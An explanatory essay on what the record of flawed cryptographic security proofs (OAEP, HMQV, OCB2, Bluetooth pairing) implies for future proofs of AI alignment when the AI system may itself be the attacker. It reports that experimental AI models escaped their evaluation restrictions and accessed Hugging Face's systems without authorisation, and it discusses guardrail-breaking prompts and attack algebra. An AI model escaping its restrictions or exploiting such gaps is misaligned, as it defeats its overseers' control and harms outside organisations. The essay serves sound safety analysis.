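# When the AI system being proved safe is itself the possible attacker: what the history of failed cryptographic proofs can and cannot predict

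## Security proofs, alignment proofs and the place of the adversary in each

Provable security is the part of cryptography in which researchers define mathematically what it means for a scheme to be safe, then prove that the scheme meets the definition, usually assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. They use proofs because testing is a poor way to establish security. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that one specification or programming error can ruin the most secure system, and that unit tests will not reveal it. Cryptographers have published such proofs for more than four decades. Some were wrong, and others were correct but described something other than the system people were using. Those published failures, hereafter "the record", are the longest experience anyone has of what happens after a proof of good behaviour is published.

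That experience matters to researchers who hope one day to prove that an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its designers and users intend and avoids serious harm of its own accord. But a cryptographic proof concerns an attacker outside the scheme with limited computing power. An AI system being proved aligned may itself be the attacker, and may be more capable than the people who wrote the proof. The cryptographic record could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide, depending on what each kind of proof asserts and where it places the adversary.

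### The security game

Cryptographers define security through a game between two procedures, a challenger that runs the scheme honestly by fixed rules and an adversary that may follow any strategy within stated limits.

*Sequences of Games*, a tutorial by Shoup (2004), takes as its first example ElGamal encryption, which is simple enough to describe in full. Everyone agrees on a group (a finite set of numbers in which multiplying or dividing always gives another member) of prime size q, and on a number γ whose powers make up the whole group. The receiver picks a secret exponent x and publishes α = γ^x. To send a message m from the group, the sender picks a fresh random exponent y and transmits β = γ^y and ζ = α^y · m. The receiver computes β^x, which equals α^y because both are γ^(xy), and divides ζ by it to get m. For example, the powers of γ = 2 modulo 23 form a group of eleven numbers.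 If the secret x is 6, the public key α is 18. A sender with y = 3 and m = 3 transmits the pair (8, 16). The receiver computes 8^6 = 13 modulo 23, then divides 16 by 13 modulo 23 to get 3.

In the game, the challenger makes the keys and gives the adversary the public one. The adversary names two messages of its own choosing. The challenger tosses a fair coin, encrypts one message or the other accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext, and the adversary guesses how the coin fell. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the adversary's advantage is the distance of its success rate from one half:

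advantage = |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|

The scheme is semantically secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, which Boneh and Shoup suggest thinking of as a number like 2^−100. Letting the adversary choose the messages makes the theorem stronger, since a procedure that cannot tell apart the encryptions of two messages it picked itself is unlikely to be able to read an unknown one.

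The word "efficient" matters because an adversary with enough computation can often win by trying every possibility. In the toy group, it can try all eleven exponents, find x = 6 and win every time. The one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length and never reuses that key, gives even an adversary with unlimited computation an advantage of exactly zero. But Claude Shannon proved that such perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as messages, so a one-gigabyte video needs a one-gigabyte key. Cryptographers therefore usually aim for protection against computationally bounded adversaries, which are limited to a stated amount of computation however cleverly they use it. Many games also cap the number of queries, which are the adversary's requests to encrypt, decrypt or sign. A concrete theorem then has the form "no adversary with running time at most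 t and at most q queries has an advantage above ε".

### Reduction to a hard problem

Nobody knows how to prove outright that ElGamal meets this definition. Shoup proves that it does if the Decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. The assumption is that no efficient procedure can distinguish triples of the form (γ^x, γ^y, γ^(xy)) from triples (γ^x, γ^y, γ^z) in which z is random and unrelated to x and y.

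The argument is a security reduction. Suppose an efficient adversary A wins the ElGamal game noticeably more than half the time. We can then build an efficient procedure D that receives a triple (α, β, δ) of unknown type and plays the challenger. D gives A α as a public key, takes A's two messages, tosses a coin to choose one, and returns the ciphertext made of β and of δ times the chosen message. It outputs "Diffie–Hellman triple" if A guesses the coin correctly and "random triple" if not. When the triple is a Diffie–Hellman one, A is playing exactly the ElGamal game and keeps its usual success rate. When the triple is random, δ acts as a one-time pad and hides the message completely, so A is right exactly half the time. D therefore outputs "Diffie–Hellman triple" more often for Diffie–Hellman triples than for random ones, and the difference is A's advantage. If the assumption holds, no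 efficient D can do this, so no such A exists.

D runs A as a subroutine and reads only its answer, so the theorem covers every procedure within the limits, including ones no one has thought of yet. It applies whether A is a person, a program or a trained model.

Most security proofs in cryptography depend on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system would require factoring a large number, and people called the system "provably secure". But, as MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* points out, no one has proved that factoring is hard. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.) The strength of a proof also depends on how much harder the problem is to solve than the scheme is to break. Menezes (2012), in *Another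 Look at Provable Security*, gives the general form of such proofs, in which an adversary that breaks the scheme in time T with probability ε yields a method that solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. For ElGamal, T′ and ε′ are nearly equal to T and ε. For a well-known signature scheme based on RSA, the guarantee from the original proof is weaker by a factor equal to the number of times the adversary may compute a hash function. Menezes allows 2^60 such computations and assumes that solving the underlying problem takes 2^80 steps. The proof then guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes 2^20 steps, about a million, which any laptop can do in an instant.

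### Five places for a gap

In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) survey their fifteen years of criticism of security proofs. They identify four components of provable security: a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions, and the proof itself. Each can be wrong even when the others are sound, and ElGamal is again a convenient example.

In the description, the receiver computes β^x, where β is assumed to belong to the group. If an attacker sends a number outside the group and the receiver does not check, the receiver's later behaviour can leak part of x. Koblitz and Menezes list several protocols that were broken because they lacked this kind of check.

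A security definition fails when the real attacker can do more than the adversary in the game. The ElGamal adversary above never gets anything decrypted. If it could request the decryption of any ciphertext except the target, it could break the scheme by multiplying ζ by γ, requesting the decryption of the altered pair, and dividing the answer by γ. The theorem remains true, but it covers only the weaker adversary. Ron Rivest noticed a similar problem with Rabin's scheme soon after it appeared.

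Hardness assumptions are beliefs, and new results can change them. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December 2026 that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, though the US National Security Agency had called such discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Sometimes a result changes those beliefs only slightly. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes a new quantum attack on two recent encryption standards, which a research version of Anthropic's Claude found and which a panel of cryptographers estimated would need far more than 2^1000 operations.

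The proof may contain a mistake, in which case, as Koblitz and Menezes put it, the assurance disappears completely. The proof may also hold only in an idealised setting.

Implementation is the fifth place where security can fail. Koblitz and Menezes treat much of it under definitions, but it is better kept separate for comparison with AI because the running code can be wrong even when the mathematics is correct. If an ElGamal program uses the same random exponent y for two messages, an eavesdropper can divide one ciphertext component ζ by the other to get the ratio of the messages. Devices also leak secrets through their timing, power use and error messages.

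A gap is a fault in any of these five places that can make the real system fail despite a published proof.

### What a proof of alignment would assert

An alignment theorem would need the same parts. It would state roughly that, for every situation in a class C, the probability that the system M violates a specification φ of acceptable behaviour is at most δ. The theorem would depend on a complete description of M (its weights, its arithmetic, and the software and tools around it) and on assumptions about the world in which M acts.

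*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which a model can be called aligned in its values only if it consistently applies human values "in novel settings", without instructions, and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming. This is hard to turn into a theorem because the theorem would have to hold for every such setting, and nobody has listed them. The framework's evidence would come from large-scale use or testing in realistic settings, which can only sample those settings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), there are 10^5000 possible prompts of a thousand tokens.

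No alignment proof exists for any frontier model, meaning any of the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI boss warns we're 'crossing a threshold'* contrasts mathematics, where researchers can reliably check a model's conclusions, with an AI agent's conduct on a computer, where no proof guarantees that a resourceful system will respect every restriction. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), frontier developers have instead adopted the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case may contain theorems, but the argument as a whole is not a theorem.

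Cryptographers can already prove something about a large model, though it has little to do with alignment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves a particular model generated a particular reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. It covers only that run, and a harmful reply would pass as easily as a helpful one. The assumed attacker is a provider who might substitute a cheaper model, or an intruder on the server. The team will not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

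Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that verification of ordinary software cannot start until someone has formally specified how the program should behave, and that surprises remain possible afterwards. MIRI expects a friendly AI to be even harder to specify than a secure or safe program. It concludes that a proof would give the AI's designers more confidence than they could otherwise have, but never certainty.

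### Position, capability and hostility

A cryptographic theorem involves a fixed, fully described scheme and an adversary of which only the limits are known. In an alignment theorem, the AI system M takes the role of the scheme. The phrase "the system is the adversary" expresses the worry that M also belongs in the adversary's role. That worry combines three separate issues, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

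Security proofs and alignment proofs can differ in where they place the adversary. Most work on AI security places the attacker outside the system. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) defines the security of an AI system as its ability to withstand attacks that aim to force its behaviour out of alignment, which assumes that the system was aligned before the attack. When the system itself may be the attacker, it produces the behaviour that the theorem describes. It also sees its own inputs and may have access to passwords and tools. However, its designers have a complete copy of it, which no cryptographer ever had of an attacker.

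An attacker's capability is separate from its position and its intentions. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The model was very good at finding attacks, but it was outside both schemes and was doing what the researchers had asked. An office clerk with a grudge and a master key, by contrast, is an insider with bad intentions but no special talent.

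The attacker in a formal security game can be any procedure that wins, with or without malice, although Koblitz and Menezes fairly describe cryptography's historical concern as "malicious human opponents". This matters for AI systems, which may attack without being told to. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models got round the restrictions meant to isolate them during a security evaluation and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechRadar reports that they did so while pursuing the objectives they had been given, and that no one had instructed them to attack an outside organisation. Whether they were hostile is debatable, but a security theorem that covered their actions would apply either way. A forecast of how often a system will look for a way round its restrictions, by contrast, depends heavily on what the system is pursuing.

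### Gap, search and use

These matters come together in one line of arithmetic. Take a system with a published proof and a fixed period of time. Let G be the event that a gap exists, S the event that something searches for it, and U the event that the searcher uses it before defenders repair it. Then

P(failure) = P(G) × P(S given G) × P(U given G and S)

The three factors in the equation need not be independent, because each is conditional on the ones before it. The equation does require "search" to include processes that come across a gap during other work, as a training run or an agent with a difficult task might. Finding the gap falls under U, since a process must find a gap before it can use it.

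A recent theorem shows why the factors need separating. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved that for any finite set of guardrails on an AI system, some prompt exists that gets the system to disregard them, so P(G) in the notation above is 1. As Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) explains, the proof gives attackers no method for finding that prompt, and Vassilev advises making the search take more resources than attackers have. Because P(G) is fixed at 1, defenders can reduce the risk only through the other two factors.

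Hostility, or at least a goal that a gap would serve, mostly affects the chance that an attacker searches for one. Capability mostly affects the chance that the search succeeds in time. Position affects both, because it determines what the attacker can see and what defenders can see of the attacker. None of the three by itself changes P(G), the probability that a gap exists, unless the system being proved safe helped write the description, definitions, assumptions, proof or code. P(G) depends on how carefully those were written.

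The cryptographic record has its own product, in which the searchers were overwhelmingly human researchers and a published break or error stands in for use. The record measures this product imperfectly, since it misses gaps that nobody has found and includes faulty proofs of schemes that nobody ever broke. Citing the record as a guide to alignment proofs means using that product as a forecast. The forecast underestimates the risk if the product for the AI system being proved safe is larger, and overestimates it if that product is smaller. The comparison covers only the chance of failure, not how much damage a failure would do.

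Whether the historical record overestimates or underestimates the risk from an AI system can depend on how often the system searches for a gap in the proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the record a gap exists in 30% of cases, something searches for it in half of those, and the search succeeds in time in a fifth of those, for a product of 3%. Suppose also that an AI system's proof has the same 30% chance of a gap, but the system's searches succeed 60% of the time. If the system searches in 90% of cases, the product is about 16%, and an estimate from the record is too low by a factor of about five. If an equally capable system searches in only 5% of cases, the product is 0.9%, and the same estimate is too high by a factor of more than three.

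## What the record of failed cryptographic proofs contains

Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs in which other cryptographers later found errors. Subtracting the year of each proof from the year of its published correction gives lags of 2 to 11 years, with a median of 7.5. Even prominent researchers have published fallacious proofs for schemes that people went on to use. Koblitz and Menezes partly blame the pressure to publish often, the rush to meet conference deadlines, and referees who do not always check proofs carefully.

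The lags are calculated from publication dates, which can be later than the date a flaw was discovered. HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on a secret key between two parties, has a lag of two years by this method. Hugo Krawczyk presented it in August 2005 at CRYPTO, a major cryptography conference, and Menezes (2007), *Another look at HMQV*, criticized it in a journal two years later. But Menezes had dated the manuscript 27 June 2005, weeks before the conference. The lag for OAEP, an encryption method from 1994, is seven years by conference dates and six by the date of the archive version, Shoup (2000), *OAEP Reconsidered*.

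These two cases, and the later failures of OCB2 and Bluetooth pairing, went wrong in different places and did very different amounts of harm.

### OAEP: a missing step

OAEP scrambles a message with fresh random bits before encrypting it with a trapdoor permutation, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. RSA is the usual choice, and RSA-OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random string r and uses two hash functions, G and H, and the permutation f:

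s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by a run of zeros)

t = H(s) ⊕ r

ciphertext = f(s, t)

The operation ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two bit strings differ and a 0 elsewhere, so applying the same string twice restores the original. The receiver reverses f, recovers r and then x, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

Cryptographers mistakenly believed they had a proof that OAEP resists an adversary who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, the kind of request that breaks ElGamal. OAEP's resistance was plausible because hardly anyone could produce a ciphertext with the zeros in place without already knowing the message inside it, so decryptions should tell the adversary nothing new. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who designed OAEP, proved in 1994 that it has a property of this kind, which they called plaintext awareness. In 1998 they and two colleagues defined a stronger property under the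 same name and proved that any scheme with it is safe against such requests. But Shoup noticed that nobody had proved that OAEP has the stronger property, or that the weaker one is enough.

Filling in the step is hard because of how the reduction works. The procedure that plays the challenger has no secret key, so it answers decryption requests by looking through the inputs on which the hash functions have run so far. It does not know the random string r* inside the target ciphertext, and an adversary might build a second ciphertext around the same r*. Shoup showed what one would look like. If the target contains s* and t*, the adversary picks a non-zero string Δ and forms

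s = s* ⊕ (Δ followed by zeros)

t = t* ⊕ H(s*) ⊕ H(s)

The receiver computes H(s) ⊕ t, gets r* again, and recovers the message x* ⊕ Δ. An adversary who obtains this decryption can cancel Δ and read the target message x*. Shoup's example assumes that the adversary can already reverse f. The reduction is supposed to use any successful adversary to reverse f, but this adversary gives it no useful information.

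Shoup then proved that the general theorem cannot be repaired by the usual methods, which are reductions that use f and the adversary only as black boxes. He did this by constructing an idealised setting in which a suitable f exists and OAEP is insecure. This did not give him an attack on RSA-OAEP, which turned out to be secure "essentially by accident", because of algebraic properties of RSA that the 1994 argument never used. The proof of its security, like the 1994 one, treats the hash functions as perfectly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model. Shoup sketched the argument for RSA with exponent 3, and other cryptographers soon extended it to every exponent. Their general reduction is so loose that it guarantees little for the 1,024-bit keys common at the time.

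### HMQV: an omitted check

HMQV is a variant of an older protocol, MQV, which requires each party to check that the public keys it receives belong to the right group. Krawczyk added hashing and offered a proof of security. He also removed the check, because the proof seemed to show that the protocol was safe without it. Removing it made HMQV faster in some settings.

Menezes found attacks that recover the victim's long-term secret key b. In the one-message version of HMQV, the attacker builds her public key and her message from a number γ whose powers repeat after t steps, where t is a small prime. The victim raises some power of γ to the exponent b and hashes the result to get the session key. Because the powers repeat, the session key depends only on the remainder when b is divided by t, and the attacker tries the t possibilities until one matches. She can test each guess against a message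 the victim has authenticated with the session key, so she does not need to see the key itself. She repeats the attack with other small primes, and the remainders together determine b.

The product of the 31 smallest primes exceeds 2^160, so an attacker who could use all of them would need at most 1,720 guesses to find a 160-bit key, compared with about 2^80 steps for the standard attack. Whether suitable numbers γ exist depends on the group. For elliptic curves (groups whose elements are points on a curve), they always exist if the victim does not check that a received point lies on the right curve.

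The attack on the two-message version is less realistic because the attacker must also learn a temporary secret. Krawczyk had claimed to prove, however, that leaking such secrets was harmless. He later conceded that one lemma relied on the missing check without stating it, and that both the one-message version and the protection against leaks need the check. He denied Menezes's claim that a more basic part of the proof was also wrong. According to Menezes, HMQV is no faster than MQV once the check is restored.

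The proof contributed to this failure because a mistaken theorem gave a designer a reason to remove a safeguard that engineers already had in place.

### OCB2: a rule that the design broke

OCB2 is a method for applying a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time, to messages of any length. It is meant to keep the message secret and to attach a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Rogaway published it in 2004 with proofs of security, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made it a standard in 2009. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu's *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* showed how to forge messages that the receiver would accept. They had been rereading the proofs for educational purposes and to look for improvements when they noticed what seemed a tiny flaw. Believing the design was sound, they tried several times to repair the proof, and those attempts led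 them to the forgeries.

The basic forgery needs one encrypted message and a few lines of algebra. Let E be the block cipher under the secret key. For each message OCB2 computes a fresh secret value L and masks the inputs to E with multiples of it, in an arithmetic where ⊕ serves as addition and 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L. Let λ be the fixed block that encodes the length of a full block. OCB2 encrypts a message of two full blocks, M1 and M2, as

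C1 = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M1)

C2 = M2 ⊕ E(4L ⊕ λ)

and adds a tag. For a message of a single block M, the ciphertext is M ⊕ E(2L ⊕ λ) and the tag is E(6L ⊕ M).

The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is λ. She then sends the receiver, under the same message number, the single block C1 ⊕ λ with the tag M2 ⊕ C2. The receiver computes E(2L ⊕ λ), which equals C1 ⊕ 2L, and decrypts the block to 2L ⊕ λ. The correct tag for that message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ λ), or E(4L ⊕ λ). This equals the tag M2 ⊕ C2 that the attacker sent, so the receiver accepts a message that the legitimate sender never encrypted.

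The forgery works because OCB2 uses the mask 2L for both an ordinary block and a final block. OCB2 relies on a component called XEX*, whose proof holds only if no mask is used in both ways, and OCB2 did not always meet that condition.

Inoue and Minematsu reported that their attacks did not break the secrecy of messages. Two weeks later another cryptographer announced a weakness in secrecy, and three days after that yet another showed how to recover whole messages. ISO began removing OCB2 from its standards. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he noted that Rogaway had been recommending a successor, OCB3, for years and that OCB3 seemed safe. The flaw had lasted fourteen years, longer than any lag in Koblitz and Menezes's table. One reason may be that people trusted the design because it had proofs. If so, publishing a proof can lower P(S given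 G), the chance that anyone searches for a gap when one exists.

### Bluetooth: a proof of a slightly different protocol

When two Bluetooth devices pair in numeric comparison mode, each displays a six-digit number and the user confirms that the numbers match. The designers wanted someone intercepting the connection to have only a one-in-a-million chance of success. In *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009), Lindell gave what he called a "rigorous proof" that the mode is secure under suitable assumptions.

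The Bluetooth devices agree on a key using points on an elliptic curve. Each device has a secret number and sends the other a public key, a point with coordinates x and y. Fischlin and Sanina observe in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* that Lindell's analysis assumes the protocol's later computations use both coordinates, whereas the standard uses only x.

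*Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, by Biham and Neumann, describes an attack that exploits this difference. The attacker intercepts both public keys and changes y to zero in each. The six-digit numbers still match, because the devices compute them from x alone. The altered point lies on a different curve, where multiplying it by any even number gives that curve's equivalent of zero. A device with an even secret number therefore computes a value that the attacker knows in advance. The attack succeeds when both secrets are even, which happens in a quarter of pairings. The attacker can raise the success rate to a half by also altering later messages. In the remaining cases the pairing fails.

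A simple check that a received point lies on the correct curve would also have prevented this attack, by exposing the altered keys. A patent had described a related attack in 2008, and the Bluetooth standard included the check as one of three optional defences. Most manufacturers instead chose to change their secret keys from time to time. After Biham and Neumann disclosed the attack, the manufacturers patched their products and the standard changed.

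Fischlin and Sanina also found that Lindell's model has each device choose a fresh secret number for every pairing, whereas the standard lets devices reuse one. They write that, strictly speaking, his result cannot guarantee even basic correctness for the real protocol.

### Four outcomes of an error

Koblitz and Menezes describe four possible outcomes when someone finds an error in a proof. Cryptographers may be able to repair the proof, they may be able to repair it only with a weaker guarantee or extra conditions, there may be neither a valid proof nor a known attack, or there may be a real attack.

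Dilithium, a post-quantum signature scheme (one designed to withstand quantum computers), is an example of the mildest outcome. NIST selected it for standardisation in 2022, and in March 2023 a team of ten researchers announced that they had found and fixed a flaw in its security analysis. Lee (2023) explained to a mailing list on post-quantum cryptography that the flaw was in the step that extends the proof from adversaries who see only the public key to adversaries who can also request signatures. It affected the analyses for both ordinary and quantum attackers. The corrected proof gives the same level of security without changing Dilithium's parameters, and the team checked the proof for ordinary attackers by computer. A second group had found the same flaw independently.

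| Outcome | Case |
|---|---|
| Cryptographers repair the proof and keep the guarantee | Dilithium |
| The repair needs special conditions or gives a weaker guarantee | RSA-OAEP |
| There is no valid proof and no known attack | OAEP with an arbitrary trapdoor permutation |
| The error leads to an attack | HMQV without the check, OCB2 |

OAEP appears twice in the table because the answer depends on the permutation. Bluetooth pairing is not in the table because the attack on it does not depend on any mistake in Lindell's reasoning. Of the five places listed earlier where a gap can lie, this gap was in the description. A list of erroneous proofs would leave it out, even though it affected products from most of the large Bluetooth manufacturers.

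The severity of an error is also hard to judge when the error is first found. The flaws in the OAEP and OCB2 proofs both looked like small omissions in long arguments, but the OCB2 flaw led to a complete break of the scheme within weeks, while the OAEP flaw did not break the deployed scheme.

### The quarrel over what the failures mean

Koblitz and Menezes object to the term "provable security" and to the confidence it encourages, but they do not want cryptographers to stop writing proofs. They would put more weight on attempts to break schemes and on sound engineering. In an earlier article, they wrote that the theorem-proof paradigm of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of the subject, answered with an angry essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), in which he called their claims "utterly wrong" and their position reactionary.

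Goldreich's main argument is that experience of normal conditions and lists of known attacks are poor guides to security, because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and deliberately looks for conditions the designer did not expect. An engineer who designs a bridge, by contrast, can rely on experience of wind and traffic. Goldreich holds that the only justifiable assumption about an attacker concerns its computing power, so a proof of security must cover any strategy the attacker might use.

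Goldreich also thinks that critics blame proofs for the faults of definitions. If a definition calls an encryption scheme secure whenever no one can work out the key, a scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted meets it. If the definition requires only that no one can recover the whole message, a scheme can meet it while leaving half of each message readable. Goldreich says that people proposed definitions of this sort and proved that schemes met them, and that when attackers broke the schemes, some observers blamed the proofs.

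Goldreich replies only briefly to the problem of errors in the proofs themselves. He considers mistakes regrettable but normal in any science, and his remedy is to apply the method more carefully. In a footnote he adds that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often" than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. That comparison matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on a proof, and he gives no figures for it. He may well be right, but designers who prove their schemes may also be more careful in general, so a difference in failure rates would not by itself show that the proofs caused it.

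Goldreich's views are closer to those of Koblitz and Menezes than their language suggests. Like them, he dislikes the term "provable security", because a result is either established or it is not. He is harsher than they are about the random oracle model and would like to see it abolished. They disagree mainly over what to believe about a scheme that closely resembles one with a proof. Koblitz and Menezes would trust an informed judgment that a small change makes no difference. Goldreich replies that nobody can know this without understanding why the proof needed the detail that has changed.

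The Bluetooth case supports Goldreich. A seemingly insignificant change, using only the x-coordinate instead of the whole curve point, gave an attacker a one-half chance of success when it should have been one in a million. The HMQV case supports Koblitz and Menezes, who warn that designers who use proofs as a guide may drop features that the proof does not appear to need. A cryptographer who trusted old engineering habits over the new theorem would have kept the check that HMQV dropped.

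The way cryptographers found the errors is better evidence that proofs improved practice. Inoue and Minematsu discovered the weakness in OCB2 by reading its proof, which gave them an explicit claim to test and a list of conditions to compare with the design. Shoup's study of the gap in OAEP's proof led him to OAEP+, a modified scheme that has a complete proof and runs almost as fast. Formal definitions helped too. Goldreich notes that attacks using unrestricted decryption requests once seemed contrived but later harmed real systems. Menezes could call HMQV insecure by its designer's own standard because his attacker did only what the formal model allowed.

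### What the record counts

None of this shows how often proofs are wrong. Koblitz and Menezes's table lists ten errors but doesn't give the total number of proofs. If cryptographers had published fifty proofs of similar importance over the same years, ten errors would mean that at least 20% were faulty, but if they had published a thousand, the figure would be at least 1%. Nobody knows the true share. To estimate it, someone would have to draw a random sample of published proofs and check all of them equally carefully.

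Counting the known errors does not give a reliable error rate, because researchers do not check all proofs with equal care. A proof for an international standard attracts readers who want to improve it or find fault with it, while a proof for a scheme that nobody adopts may never have a careful reader after the referees. The famous cases could overstate the error rate if attention brings errors to light, or understate it if important proofs receive more care before publication. Reports of attacks have the same limitation. Gutmann (2017), in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, drew attention to a paper that broke three schemes for keeping tamper-evident logs, all with security proofs. Those three failures do not show how many logging schemes with proofs have survived.

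Even the number of failed proofs is uncertain. The Dilithium flaw lay in a general technique for building signature schemes, and Lee warned that many more papers might be affected, so a list could count it as one error or as dozens. Proofs that share a technique are also not fully independent, since a thousand papers that use the same faulty lemma can all be wrong.

The record can be read as a count of gaps or as a count of attacks, with different results. As a count of gaps it is too low, and the lags before correction suggest how many could be missing. If the median lag of 7.5 years were typical of all errors that eventually come to light, more than half of those in proofs published in 2020 would still have no published correction in 2026. Even that estimate is too low, because the median covers only errors that someone found, and a table published in 2019 could not include errors from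 2015 that took more than four years to correct.

A list of faulty proofs is not an accurate count of attacks. It includes errors that harmed nobody, like those in the analyses of Dilithium and RSA-OAEP, but omits failures like Bluetooth's, where the proof was not the problem, and any flaw that an intelligence agency or criminal found and kept secret. Even a count of published attacks would not show how many people were harmed, because most of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers who warned the people responsible.

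Counting gaps gives evidence about P(G) in the earlier equation, while counting attacks gives evidence about the whole product, which also depends on who was searching. OCB2 had the same flaw in 2017 as in 2018, when it was discovered, but a 2017 count of gaps would have omitted it, and a 2017 count of attacks would have included OCB2 as a success for provable security.

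## What a more capable attacker can and cannot do to a correct proof

The flaw in OCB2 went unnoticed for fourteen years, and a more capable reader might have found it in an afternoon. If a proof has no flaw, though, it is not obvious that a more capable attacker has any advantage. The argument that it has none is short:

1. A security theorem covers every procedure within stated limits, including procedures cleverer than anything its authors could have devised.
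2. An AI system is a computation that runs within those limits.
3. The proof is correct and its assumptions are true.

If all three premises hold, the guarantee applies to the AI system as it does to any other attacker.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a programme for controlling advanced AI on this argument. They write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or "do what is provably impossible". Under their proposal, people would write a specification with AI help, and AI systems would write software together with a proof that it meets the specification. Hardware would run a program only if its proof passed a check. The AI systems could not write the proof checker, which can be very small. One checker for the Metamath proof language takes only 300 lines of Python.

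The claim that a theorem covers every procedure is well supported, because a reduction like the one for ElGamal does not depend on how the adversary works internally. But the theorem covers only the moves that the game allows.

An AI system also runs within some limits, since any physical machine performs finitely many steps. But the limits in a theorem are specific numbers, and someone has to check that the system stays below them. Defenders can often cap the number of queries, but they have less control over an attacker's computing time.

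Most of the difficulty is in knowing whether the assumptions are true. The proof for ElGamal, for example, assumes that the Decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. An attacker who solves it does nothing "provably impossible", to use Tegmark and Omohundro's phrase, which fits only theorems that need no unproved assumption.

### Computing power and ingenuity

The one-time pad's security proof does not assume that any problem is hard to compute. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the four bits 1011. If the key was 1011, the message was 0000, and if the key was 0100, the message was 1111. Each of the sixteen possible messages goes with exactly one of the sixteen keys. The sender picked the key at random, so the eavesdropper knows no more about the message than before. Trying every key only produces a list of every possible message, and neither a faster computer nor a better idea can shorten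 it. An ingenious eavesdropper would instead look for mistakes in how people use the pad, such as using one key for two messages, which lets the eavesdropper cancel the key by combining the two ciphertexts.

ElGamal is different because only one exponent x fits the public key, and anyone who finds it can decrypt every message encrypted with that key. The messages are safe only because finding x takes so much work, which an attacker can get through with more computing power or reduce with a better method.

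More computing power and a better algorithm have very different effects. Suppose the fastest known attack on an ElGamal system takes 2^128 steps, and the attacker performs 10^18 steps a second. The attack would take about 11 trillion years, or 11 million years with a million times as much computing power. Now suppose the attacker keeps the original computers but discovers a method that needs only the square root of the old number of steps, which is 2^64. The attack would take 18 seconds. To finish that quickly with the old method, the attacker would need about 18 billion billion times as much hardware.

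The theorem would still be true after such a discovery, but the Diffie–Hellman problem that it relies on would now be easy.

Improvements of this size have happened before. Koblitz and Menezes list a signature scheme whose designer estimated that solving the underlying problem would take 2^t steps. Other researchers then found a method that takes 2^(t/2). The designers of an encryption scheme claimed that two versions would each take at least 2^80 steps to break, but attackers recovered the private keys in 5 and 30 minutes. Another scheme, meant to withstand 2^128 steps, was broken in a few seconds. All three relied on new problems that few people had studied. Older problems have usually held up better, and some improvements still leave a scheme impractical to break. For example, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the attack Anthropic's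 model found on HAWK cut the estimated work for one version from 2^150 to 2^108.

### A collision that nobody has found

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that the lack of a proof implies a flaw. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they reason, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

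Any true property of a fully described finite machine can in principle be proved by checking every state. But a machine with a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion states, so the only proof may be too long to write down. An engineer who fails to find a proof therefore cannot conclude that there is a flaw.

Even if a violation exists, an attacker may not be able to find it. Every device with a password will let in a stranger who enters that password. For every message there is a string that would pass as a valid signature, whether or not the owner of the key ever signed the message. If security required that no such string exist, no digital signature would be secure, including those that Tegmark and Omohundro want their hardware to check.

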